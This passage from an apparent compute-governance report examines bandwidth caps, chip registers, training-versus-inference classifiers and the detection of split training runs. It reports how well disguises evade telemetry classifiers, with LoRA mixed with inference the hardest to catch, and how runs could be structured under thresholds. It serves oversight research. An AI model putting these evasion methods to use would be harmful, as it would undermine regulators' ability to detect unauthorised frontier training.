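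The compute behind synthetic data includes all the compute used to train the model that generated it. Casper and colleagues want developers to count the training of such "teacher" models. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which it partly learned. Accounts of the European rule conflict on this point. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a distilled model's compute as including the original model's, which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for parent models described earlier.

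If each certificate named the owner of every source, the gate could leave out entries that belong to other developers, and so count the teacher only when the same developer trained both models, as suggested earlier. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, which would stop partners from claiming the exemption for each other's models. Companies that cooperated secretly could still claim it.

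## Limiting cluster size and the bandwidth between chips

Limiting how many chips can work together is simpler than tracing every operation through a cluster, which requires tamper-proof processors that are probably years away. If chips can exchange data at full speed only within a fixed group, nobody can practically train a frontier model on them without approval, and inspectors don't have to count operations or know what the chips are computing.

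The group can be fairly large. In three years, roughly its useful life, one of the example chips performs about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP at 40% utilisation. An isolated group of 2,600 chips would therefore wear out before it reached 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit of 2,000 chips would not affect a university that has a few hundred. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would have to be about 260 chips.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

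Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced this idea in 2024 as the "fixed set". The subtitle of their paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that would exempt certain chips from US export controls. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, chips come assembled in a pod. Each chip accepts fast connections only from the others in its pod, and the pod's link to the outside is slow. A root of trust, a protected component that the rest of the system relies on, helps the chips detect altered firmware or an added chip, and they stop working if they detect either.

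Replacing failed chips is a problem here too. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) derives a rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours from Meta's training of Llama 3.1. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure about every 16 days. The pod would need a secure way to accept a replacement chip without also accepting an extra one.

A fixed set also can't easily grow for an approved run. As an alternative, O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it communicates with and can't communicate with more than a set number. A trusted body can change that number with an authorised message. In a multi-party system, the chips would accept the message only if enough keyholders had signed it. For the example run, the message could raise the cap to 100,000 for a list of named chips and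 expire after 35 days. The chips would then return to the small cap automatically, even if the operator had cut them off from the keyholders.

Nobody has yet shown that a cap can be adjusted remotely without giving moderately skilled attackers a way to raise it themselves, and O'Gara and colleagues leave the question open.

### Where to put the limit

The limit is easiest to put in management software because it already has a map of the cluster. A limit there would restrict a cloud provider's customers, but not the operator.

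Chips, network cards and switches are harder to alter, but each can detect only the devices directly connected to it, so a chip capped at 127 partners could pass data through one of them to thousands of others. The encrypted links described earlier would prevent this if the keyholders gave decryption keys only to chips in the same pod. The limit also has to cover every connection out of the chip. If it applied only to NVLink, an operator could send the data over PCIe to the server's main processor and on to other chips. This would be slower, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding further delay to PCIe to discourage it.

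Inspectors could also limit bandwidth in existing clusters using equipment outside the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes network equipment with a physical switch between a fast setting, such as 400 Gbit/s, and a slow one, such as 1 Mbit/s. Cameras and occasional visits would confirm the setting, so inspectors would not need access to the operator's code, data or weights. A metal enclosure around each pod would block signals from hidden radio transmitters. The paper rates this approach as highly feasible within two years.

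To approve the example run, the keyholders would have the switches on about 780 pods of 128 chips set to fast. But the operator could also set them to fast without the keyholders' approval, so a government leaving a treaty or carrying out a coup could restore its full cluster almost at once. Physical switches would give the keyholders a warning, whereas a cap inside the chips could prevent the run.

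### Gradients and tokens

Bandwidth matters because of how developers divide up training. In data parallelism, the most common method, each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average their gradients so that all the copies stay the same. There is one gradient for each parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, each group has to send

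10¹¹ × 2 bytes = 200 GB.

The table shows how long this takes over a single link, and how long it takes for the trillion-parameter model.

| Speed of the link | 100 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 185 days |

Inside a data centre, the chips send their shares of the gradients at the same time, so 128 links of 400 Gbit/s would need only a third of a second for the larger model. The example run needs that speed because, at the roughly 16 million tokens per step used for Llama 3.1, it would have about a million steps, or one every 2.4 seconds. If the gradients had to leave each pod at 1 Mbit/s, the run would take half a million years.

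Text inference needs far less bandwidth because only tokens enter and leave the pod. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 17 bits are enough to identify each one. At the example cluster's ceiling of 20 million tokens per second, each pod of 128 chips would handle about 26,000 tokens per second, or less than half a megabit per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as running inference on it.

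Developers can also split a model by layer, putting the first few layers in one pod and the next few in another. The pods then exchange activations, the intermediate results for each token, instead of gradients. In the same proposal's example, a 1 Mbit/s link could carry activations for only 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that rate 100-fold, sending the activations for 16.7 trillion tokens would take more than 400 years.

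### Ordinary work that needs fast links

A strict cap would also interfere with some work that the gate should leave alone. Loading the 405-billion-parameter model into a pod at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days, so the proposal allows short periods of fast traffic, for example every 48 hours. An operator could use these periods to send out trained weights, so allowing only incoming data at high speed would be safer.

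Serving a very large mixture-of-experts model can need fast links all the time. Such a model has many separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. If all the experts fit in one pod, the traffic between them stays inside and the cap does no harm. If they are spread over several pods, the cluster has to send each token's activations to the right experts and back again at every layer. Suppose a model has 60 such layers, uses 8 experts in each, and represents a token with 8,000 16-bit numbers. If all these experts are in other pods, one token causes

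60 × 8 × 2 × 16,000 bytes ≈ 15 MB

of traffic, which takes two minutes at 1 Mbit/s.

Whether the experts fit depends on memory. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 TB. At two bytes per weight, a model with 5 trillion parameters would fill that, leaving no room for users' conversations. A pod of 16 H100s has 1.28 TB and couldn't hold even the trillion-parameter model. Operators may also want to spread a smaller model over several pods, because each expert handles only a fraction of the tokens, so keeping its chips busy takes many conversations at once. Newer chips make memory less of a problem. According to Rahman, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has nearly 14 TB. Still, the keyholders would have to increase the permitted pod size as models grew, or the cap would make the best public services slow and expensive.

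Images and video are difficult because the files are large. At 1 Mbit/s, a whole pod could send only one 1-megabyte image every eight seconds. Under the proposal, some pods could handle only text, while those that generate images get faster links and closer supervision. Large weather models need fast links too, because neighbouring regions of the simulated atmosphere have to exchange data at every step. They would need an exemption, and someone would have to check that the exempt job was a weather model.

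### Training with little communication

The bandwidth figures for training assume that groups exchange gradients after every step. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to exchange them much less often. One of these methods, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), works like this:

1. Every group starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 100.
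3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
4. The groups average these differences, use the average to update the old weights, and start again from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two groups change it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences, 0.10 and 0.06, average 0.08, so the simplest update gives both groups 0.92. DiLoCo also takes earlier updates into account when it applies the average. Each exchange is as large as before, but the groups now need only one every 100 steps.

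The original experiments matched ordinary training on a model with 150 million parameters while exchanging data only once every 500 steps. Later work on a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than the baseline when exchanging data every 125 steps, and fell further behind when exchanging it every 500.

DiLoCo still needed a fast link for each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the method so that the groups exchange a few layers at a time, keep training while the data is on its way, and shorten each number they send to 4 bits. In a test with a billion-parameter model and 250 billion tokens, ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and the new method exchanged 11, about 400 times less. Both models ended with the same loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text.

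The same test shows that a moderate bandwidth cap would achieve little. Douillard and colleagues report that, with unlimited bandwidth, ordinary training and their method both take 6.75 hours. At 1 Gbit/s, ordinary training takes 1,097 hours and their method takes 8.75. Their simulations suggest that, with their method, models with up to 100 billion parameters would need 1 to 5 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, compared with 100 to 300 Gbit/s for ordinary training. A larger model spends longer computing each step, which leaves more time to send its data.

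Douillard and colleagues trained only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and their main experiments used only two groups. The method can also be fragile. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reimplemented only the part that continues training during an exchange, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 500 steps with the published settings and after about 900 with another set. Exchanging a few layers at a time, which this version left out, probably keeps training stable.

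*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) takes the approach further by letting each group work at its own pace while a central program combines the updates. It reports results comparable to ordinary training for both dense and mixture-of-experts models, even when hardware keeps failing. This matters for enforcement because disconnecting one group would no longer stop the run.

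*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join or leave without permission. The model was broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. According to Rahman, the run compressed its updates 146-fold, spent 94.5% of its time computing, and used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That total is above the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, but the example cluster could do the same work in 3.3 hours. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 200 such runs.

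### How strict a cap would have to be

These methods shrink the difference between training and inference traffic without removing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that developers could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100. Llama's training traffic would then be about 150 times its inference traffic, down from 1.5 million times.

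On the same assumption, each pod in the example run would need about 670 Mbit/s, leaving aside whether it has enough memory. At 100 Mbit/s, the speed of a home internet connection, the run would take about six months instead of 29 days, so a cap at that level would only delay a patient operator. A 1 Mbit/s cap would still work, because the run would take more than 50 years. But after another 100-fold improvement, that cap would offer no more protection than the 100 Mbit/s cap does now.

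A cap could also fail if training changes. In reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, pods can produce text separately and send out only the text, which looks like inference traffic. If a future frontier run consisted mostly of such work, even limiting links to 1 Mbit/s might not slow it much.

Bandwidth is therefore a poor basis for deciding who needs authorization. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer FLOP as the trigger and would use bandwidth for secondary checks, because bandwidth is more complex and varies more between systems. O'Gara and colleagues expect low-communication training to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens licences, since a licensed chip uses up its allowance wherever it is. A strict cap is probably most useful in monitored buildings that serve text models, where it adds a second barrier and has little downside.

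### Registering clusters by speed and memory

A cap works only on chips that inspectors know about. Rahman's simulations suggest that training runs above existing thresholds are feasible on clusters below proposed registration limits, though at costs that rise steeply with scale. The simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, so its estimates are least certain for the largest runs. Results from Covenant-72B have since supported the simulator's predictions at 72 billion parameters.

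Rahman examines a 2025 proposal for an international agreement that would require registration of any cluster faster than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That threshold is roughly 6,300 times lower than the one in Executive Order 14110, but it is still based only on speed.

Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster can be slow enough to avoid registration and still hold a large model. In low-communication training, each group normally needs its own copy of the model and the extra numbers used to update it. Douillard and colleagues count three 4-byte numbers per parameter, or 12 bytes, for ordinary training. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.2 TB, and the trillion-parameter model needs 12 TB.

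The proposed memory limit is 1,280 GB, the total memory of 16 H100s, and a cluster that exceeded either limit would have to register. A developer avoiding registration could train a smaller model on far more text than is efficient, or split a larger model between sites that constantly exchange activations. Rahman estimates that, because of the memory limit, training a model of the same quality would require about five times as many sites, and that a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about half as much again.

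Most small users would be unaffected. Workstations with four to eight graphics processors and standard eight-chip servers with 640 GB of memory fall below the limit. Rendering farms do too, because their processors use a kind of memory that doesn't count toward it. A university with a few hundred AI chips would have to register but could keep working without asking the keyholders.

### Tracking the chips

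Training hidden across several sites needs more chips than training in one place, because it uses them less efficiently. A register that records who owns each chip, and every sale and disposal, would make it harder to collect chips unnoticed. Chips could also help to confirm their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a private key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. The chip's private key needs the same protection as a meter's.

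US legislators have considered such a requirement for exports. According to CSIS, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, and these might include periodic location checks. CSIS also cites estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. A register that missed 100,000 of these chips would leave out enough for the example cluster, if they were as fast as the chips in that cluster.

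Older chips may never support location checks. They remain useful because developers can combine different types in one run, so an operator could add unregistered old chips to a registered cluster. Rahman therefore recommends measures that don't depend on new hardware. His ratings, which are judgements and not test results, are these:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
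|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

Monitoring internet traffic is a poor way to detect low-communication training, because most traffic is encrypted and the volume such training needs may not stand out. Capping everyone's connection speed would slow this training only if the cap were so low that the public would be unlikely to accept it.

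Whistleblowers are more promising, since running hundreds of sites takes many more people than running one data centre. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Rahman suggests similar rewards for reporting unauthorized training. This would work less well against a government, which can threaten its staff and keep foreign investigators away from them.

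Inspectors who find one site may discover evidence of the others, and they can use records of large chip purchases to decide where to look. But they would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time, because with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining sites could continue training after the first was shut down.

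## Telling training from inference

The example cluster performs 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days whether it trains a frontier model or answers customers' questions. To let the cluster serve customers without authorization, the gate needs a workload classifier, a program that labels a chip's work as training, inference or something other than AI. The classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 mostly rely on telemetry, such as power, temperature and memory readings, which shows how a chip is working but not what it computes.

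### What training does that inference doesn't

Training and inference both begin with a forward pass through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change (the gradient), and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. When many chips train a model together, they exchange gradients between the backward pass and the update.

Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that no disguise can remove the extra energy this requires. But an inspector can use this difference only if they know how many tokens the chips processed. The example cluster might draw about the same power whether it trained the trillion-parameter model on 6.7 million tokens per second or ran inference on 20 million.

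The number of operations per byte read from memory does not always distinguish training from inference either. The low figure given earlier for inference applies to decode, the stage in which a chatbot generates its answer. In the preceding stage, prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt, which can keep the arithmetic circuits as busy as training does. Rahman and Tajdari used an H100 to test 286 configurations of work other than training, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training.

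Numerical precision is weak evidence too. Changing the number format shifts the ratio of operations to bytes even if the task stays the same. Inference often uses 8-bit numbers, but so does some training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained with the same mixture of 16-bit and 8-bit formats in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

The optimizer update is easier to recognise. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so its arithmetic circuits wait for data and its power draw dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this dip distinguishes training from inference better than anything else they measured.

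Exchanging gradients also affects power draw, because chips training a model in a large cluster alternate between computing at high power and communicating at lower power about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect this rhythm to be visible at a building's electricity meter. Chips serving a chatbot don't share a rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

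The most direct evidence of training is that the weights change. A chip serving a chatbot can use the same weights for weeks, while a chip used for training rewrites them at every step. Ordinary telemetry doesn't show this because the amount of memory in use stays the same. Detecting it would take a trusted component, such as a flexHEG processor, that compares fingerprints of the weights over time. Training also needs about six times as much memory per parameter as inference, but an inference server may use the difference to store users' conversations.

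### Nine counters, read once a second

Classifiers already worked well when operators weren't trying to fool them. In April 2026, Ansari cited one that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

The experimenters used nine counters that Nvidia's standard management software can read without slowing the chip. Two show how busy the processor and the memory are, and the others show memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over PCIe. The experimenters took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop processor to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video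 rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to a 30-second window of readings. The checks use 166 features calculated from the readings, such as how much the power varies and whether it rises and falls regularly. To test the classifier fairly, the experimenters never put windows from the same run in both the training data and the test data.

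The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. Labelling everything as training would have been right about 62% of the time, because that was training's share of the runs. The classifier recognised 98.9% of the training windows and mistook 3.06% of the others for training. At that false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment if the whole example cluster were running inference, so a gate could not act on single windows.

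The method also worked on chips missing from its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari left out any one GPU model, the classifier was still more than 99% accurate on that model. This matters because operators replace their chips every few years. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU did much worse, and its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50%.

### How disguises affected the results

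The experimenters tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. After each round, they added the new disguises to the classifier's training data and devised others. A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads missed every run that used one particular disguise. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected every run that used it.

A regulator can't expect to have examples of every disguise. The more useful figures therefore come from classifiers that had learned from the other disguises but not the one in the test:

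| Class of disguise | Families | Average detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip is used | 6 | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 1 | 98% |
| Resembling work other than AI | 2 | 99–100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 3 | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 2 | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 4 | 99.6–100% |
| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 2 | 43–87% |

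The average over all 20 families was 92.2%. The lowest figure, 43%, was for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of new ones. The disguise mixed this fine-tuning with a lot of inference, and whoever designed it had access to an earlier version of the classifier.

That result is less worrying for a gate at 10²⁶ FLOP, because LoRA suits small changes to a finished model, such as adding a hidden loyalty, which would stay far below the threshold. Pre-training a frontier model requires changing all its weights many times. Disguised training of a whole model was easier to detect, at 87%, even when the person disguising it knew the classifier.

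Rahman and Tajdari consider disguises uneconomic at frontier scale, but they leave the performance penalty of the hardest ones to future research. They also connected a desktop computer to an electricity meter and found that four of the disguises raised the power drawn by parts other than the graphics chip. Those parts drew about 70 to 80 watts during honest AI and scientific work, and 180 to 230 watts with the disguises. The chip's own counters could not measure this increase.

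### A probe on the power cable

An operator who controls the software that reads a chip's counters can send false readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the cables supplying power to an H200, a data-centre chip. The probe measured changes in the current ten million times a second. The inspector owns the probe, so the operator can affect its readings only by changing what the chip does.

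Researchers made 930 five-second recordings of a chip doing honest work. The chip ran inference and three forms of training on each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models absent from its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right for 55% of the recordings.

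Such precise equipment may be unnecessary. Almost all the signal's power was at frequencies below 20 kHz, and reducing the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. A larger obstacle is that the example cluster would need 100,000 probes, and inspectors would need access to the building.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings with four kinds of disguise. The table shows the probable range of the average detection rate and, for the four models with published figures, how much training slowed.

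| Disguise | Detection after learning from honest work only | Detection after also learning from the other disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

LoRA was again the hardest to detect because its optimizer update is so short that it hardly affects the average of a five-second recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule based on the brief dip in power, which raised detection from 48–88% to at least 98%. They set the rule so that it caused no false positives in their own honest recordings, but it did cause some in recordings they had held out when setting it.

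Losing 28% to 69% of its speed would lengthen the example run from 29 days to between 40 and 94, and raise its cost from $390 million to between $540 million and $1.3 billion. The delay and expense might deter a company, but perhaps not a government planning to keep power. The longer run would still give inspectors more time, and any inference mixed in to disguise it would add to the chips' FLOP count.

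The inference recordings all show forward passes like those in prefill, and none shows decode, the phase in which a chatbot writes its answer. Decode puts very different demands on a chip, so the 97% accuracy may not carry over to a working chatbot.

### Checking declared work instead

A classifier can fail badly under new conditions even when the chip is the same. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested both of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings of an H200. The one trained on disguised workloads labelled 100% of honest prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it, but missed every window of a training run hidden beside inference. Kimpson used slower measuring equipment and a model with only 168 million parameters, so his results don't show which classifier is better. But a regulator would face similar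 mismatches in a real data centre.

Kimpson's alternative is to check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. An inspector first records the chip while it runs only the declared work, then flags anything that looks different. This method needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes classification from power readings as difficult against a state, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples.

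In Kimpson's experiments, the check flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The disguises were not designed to defeat this check, and they did not include the mixture of LoRA training and inference that had been very hard to classify elsewhere.

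The reference recording is the check's weak point. If training makes up even 5% of one part of the recording, the check can miss a hidden run completely and still appear to work normally. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure the operator couldn't train anything while they were recording. They would also have to record every declared workload, because the check flagged all prefill when the reference contained no examples of it.

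An alarm from this check also shows only that the work is undeclared. In the window-level tests, programs unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time, and so did training whose results the chip discarded. The method could suit a data centre that serves one chatbot all month. It would suit a university poorly unless the gate applied it only to very large jobs, because researchers there start new programs every day.

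### One meter for a whole building

A single meter on a building's supply cable would be much easier to install than 100,000 probes. Kimpson and colleagues developed a method that searches such a meter's readings for the rhythm of training. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the method tracks it over time instead of looking for one fixed frequency. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

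The tests of the method used simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms on 1% of the inference recordings. Only one of eight kinds of disguise defeated it, which was to vary the amount of work greatly from step to step. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs.

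In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. With that increase, the example run would take 56 to 106 days and use 1.9 to 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The disguise would therefore make it harder to stay below a compute threshold, because a working FLOP meter would count the extra compute.

Nobody has confirmed these figures in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference's power draw, and they assumed that all the chips work in step. With a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips would have its own rhythm, and the combined signal might be harder to follow. Batteries large enough to smooth the building's power draw would remove the signal completely, and operators may have legitimate reasons to install equipment that partly smooths the draw. Other machinery with a regular cycle can cause false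 alarms.

### When neither the chip nor its host can be trusted

The problem is harder when the inspector has no probe and the operator may have altered both the chip and its host computer. For this case, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, propose sending the chip puzzles over a network and timing its answers. A chip that is busy with something else will answer late. Different puzzles test different parts of the chip, including the circuits that multiply matrices, which perform most of the computation in AI.

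They also tested a way to check whether a chip's memory is in use. The inspector fills part of the memory with random data and asks questions that the chip can answer quickly only if the data is still there. In their experiment, 60 gigabytes of data occupied most of an H100's memory. Moving the data to the host computer delayed the answers by more than 350 milliseconds. Running a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out and also caused a visible delay.

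These measurements show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not whether it is training. The experiments used only inference as the competing work, and Monfared and colleagues give no rates of false positives or missed detections. The burden on honest users is also high, because continuous puzzles slow the permitted work and the memory test leaves an H100 with about 20 gigabytes for everything else.

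Even that might not prevent a large run. Training the trillion-parameter model would take 12 terabytes plus space for intermediate results, and the 12 terabytes would fit in the remaining memory of 600 chips. The tests seem most useful for checking chips that an operator claims are idle. A gate would still need other evidence to distinguish a chatbot from a training run.

### From eight GPUs to 100,000

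The experiments with chip counters used at most eight GPUs at a time, one twelve-thousandth of the example cluster. The largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger training runs to remain distinguishable from inference because the chips have to communicate so much, and their results with several GPUs support this. But communication inside one server differs from communication between thousands of servers, and low-communication training would weaken the communication signal.

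Their data also lacks inference for many users at once, which is the main workload the gate needs to exempt, so the 3.06% false-positive rate could be quite different in a public service, where demand changes from minute to minute. All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, and someone who programs the chip at a lower level might find others. Nobody in these studies tested Google's TPUs or other non-Nvidia chips.

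Trust in the readings matters even more than scale. The 98.2% figure assumes that nobody can alter the counters, replace their readings in transit or tamper with the classifier. A cloud provider can ensure this when it monitors its customers. If the operator itself is under suspicion, the counters need the protected hardware described earlier, or inspectors need their own probes.

### Reinforcement learning looks mostly like inference

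Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem for these classifiers, because the model spends much of the run writing answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which writing answers took roughly 70%, 85% or more than 90% of each step. It also notes that the software used to write these answers is the same software used to serve customers. A classifier that labels such a run window by window will label most windows "inference", and those labels will be correct for those windows.

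When a training run includes inference, developers often put the two jobs on different chips. In *RLPE* (2026), a small experiment in teaching a model to write prompts, each run used five chips. Two trained the model, one ran the current version to produce prompts, and two ran another model to grade the results, so three of the five did only inference. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes the same arrangement on a larger cluster, with a small group of chips for training and a larger group for writing answers.

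Writing text takes up a larger share of chip time than of operations, because a chip that writes one token at a time uses little of its arithmetic capacity. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so writing accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains once on every token. If the model writes four tokens for each one used in training, writing takes 8 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used in training, or 57% of the total.

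Suppose the example cluster performs 10²⁶ FLOP of this kind of reinforcement learning. A gate that counted only the chips labelled "training" would record 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first case and 4.3 × 10²⁵ in the second. The run would stay below the threshold in both cases, even if every chip were labelled correctly.

None of the classifier experiments described here included reinforcement learning. The 867 training runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data were ordinary training, fine-tuning, or disguised versions of the two. Reinforcement learning alternates long periods of text generation with short periods of training, and nobody knows how well their classifier would recognise those short periods or how often genuine inference would resemble them.

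Repeated transfers of updated weights are a physical sign that could help distinguish reinforcement learning from inference, because the chips that generate answers during training need fresh copies as the model changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, explains that the usual update assumes the answers came from the model being trained. *MOLT* (2026), which describes software for such runs, reports keeping two copies of a 753-billion-parameter model in close agreement, one for generating answers and one for training. At two bytes per weight, each full refresh of that model would transfer about 1.5 terabytes per copy.

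A chatbot's weights would normally change much less often. An attestation that a chip has used the same weights all month would therefore be good evidence that it isn't generating answers with the latest version of a model in training. The chip could still be grading answers, because the grading model can stay the same throughout the run, or producing synthetic data for a later run.

### Using the labels in a gate

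For reinforcement learning, the gate has to classify the run as a whole and count every chip that contributes to it, including those that only generate or grade answers. The log of data exchanges described earlier would include these chips automatically. Until such logs exist, a cloud provider could combine the labels with its own records of which chips communicate.

If a job's chips alternate between generating output and training, the provider should count all their work on that job, including the periods labelled "inference". An "inference" label should exempt a large job only if the model's weights stay the same and the job's chips don't send results to a training run. Under this rule, the provider would not have to guess each chip's purpose from its power draw alone.

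Most jobs don't need to be classified, because the gate can clear any job that uses less than the 14 million chip-hours calculated earlier and isn't part of a larger run. The classifier is needed mainly for services that run on tens of thousands of chips for weeks. These services are few enough that inspectors can record each one's normal power patterns, check its weights and investigate repeated alarms.

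This arrangement would work best for a cloud provider's customers. If the operator owns the building, inspectors could start with a power meter they control and add probes to a random sample of chips. A sample would probably catch a run that used most of the cluster. If only 1% of the chips were training while the rest ran inference, a random sample of 100 would miss all the training chips about 37% of the time, so inspectors would also need to know which chips were connected.

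## Detecting a large run split across jobs, accounts and providers

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone with $54,000 to hide could make six deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report. This is called structuring, and it is itself a crime. A developer could avoid an authorization threshold the same way, by splitting a run into jobs that each stay below it. Seferis and Fist (2026) call this compute structuring and propose a way for cloud providers to detect it in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*.

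Banks can detect structuring because they know their customers. Many countries require banks to vet customers and report suspicious transactions, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Cloud providers would need similar rules, but they have an advantage over banks, which handle interchangeable banknotes. A job that continues an earlier job's training must first receive that job's partly trained weights, which take up terabytes for a frontier model.

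### Three forms of split run

The simplest way to split a run is into consecutive jobs. The developer trains for a few days, saves the weights and loads them into a new job, perhaps at another provider and under another name. Seferis and Fist consider this the most economically feasible form of splitting, because the training hardly changes.

The developer can also run the jobs in parallel. Each account trains its own copy of the model, and the copies regularly exchange updates. Seferis and Fist doubted this would work at frontier scale, because the experiments they cited used models of at most about a billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter Covenant model has since weakened that objection.

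The third form is disguise. A developer could add fake internet traffic to make training look like a chatbot, or imitate a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity and never reduces the operations, speed or bandwidth that training needs. This holds for operations, but low-communication training does reduce the bandwidth.

Their list leaves out jobs that pass on text instead of weights. For example, one job could generate synthetic data for the next to train on. In the earlier example, the first job would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and output about 4 terabytes of selected text for the second. A provider that searched only for transferred weights would miss the connection between the two jobs.

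### How the method works

Seferis and Fist's method needs only information about each job's size, timing and data traffic:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is. If the customer declares training, the provider accepts that label.
2. For every other job, the provider compares the total operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between servers with set limits. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two as potential training. The provider ignores jobs below all three.
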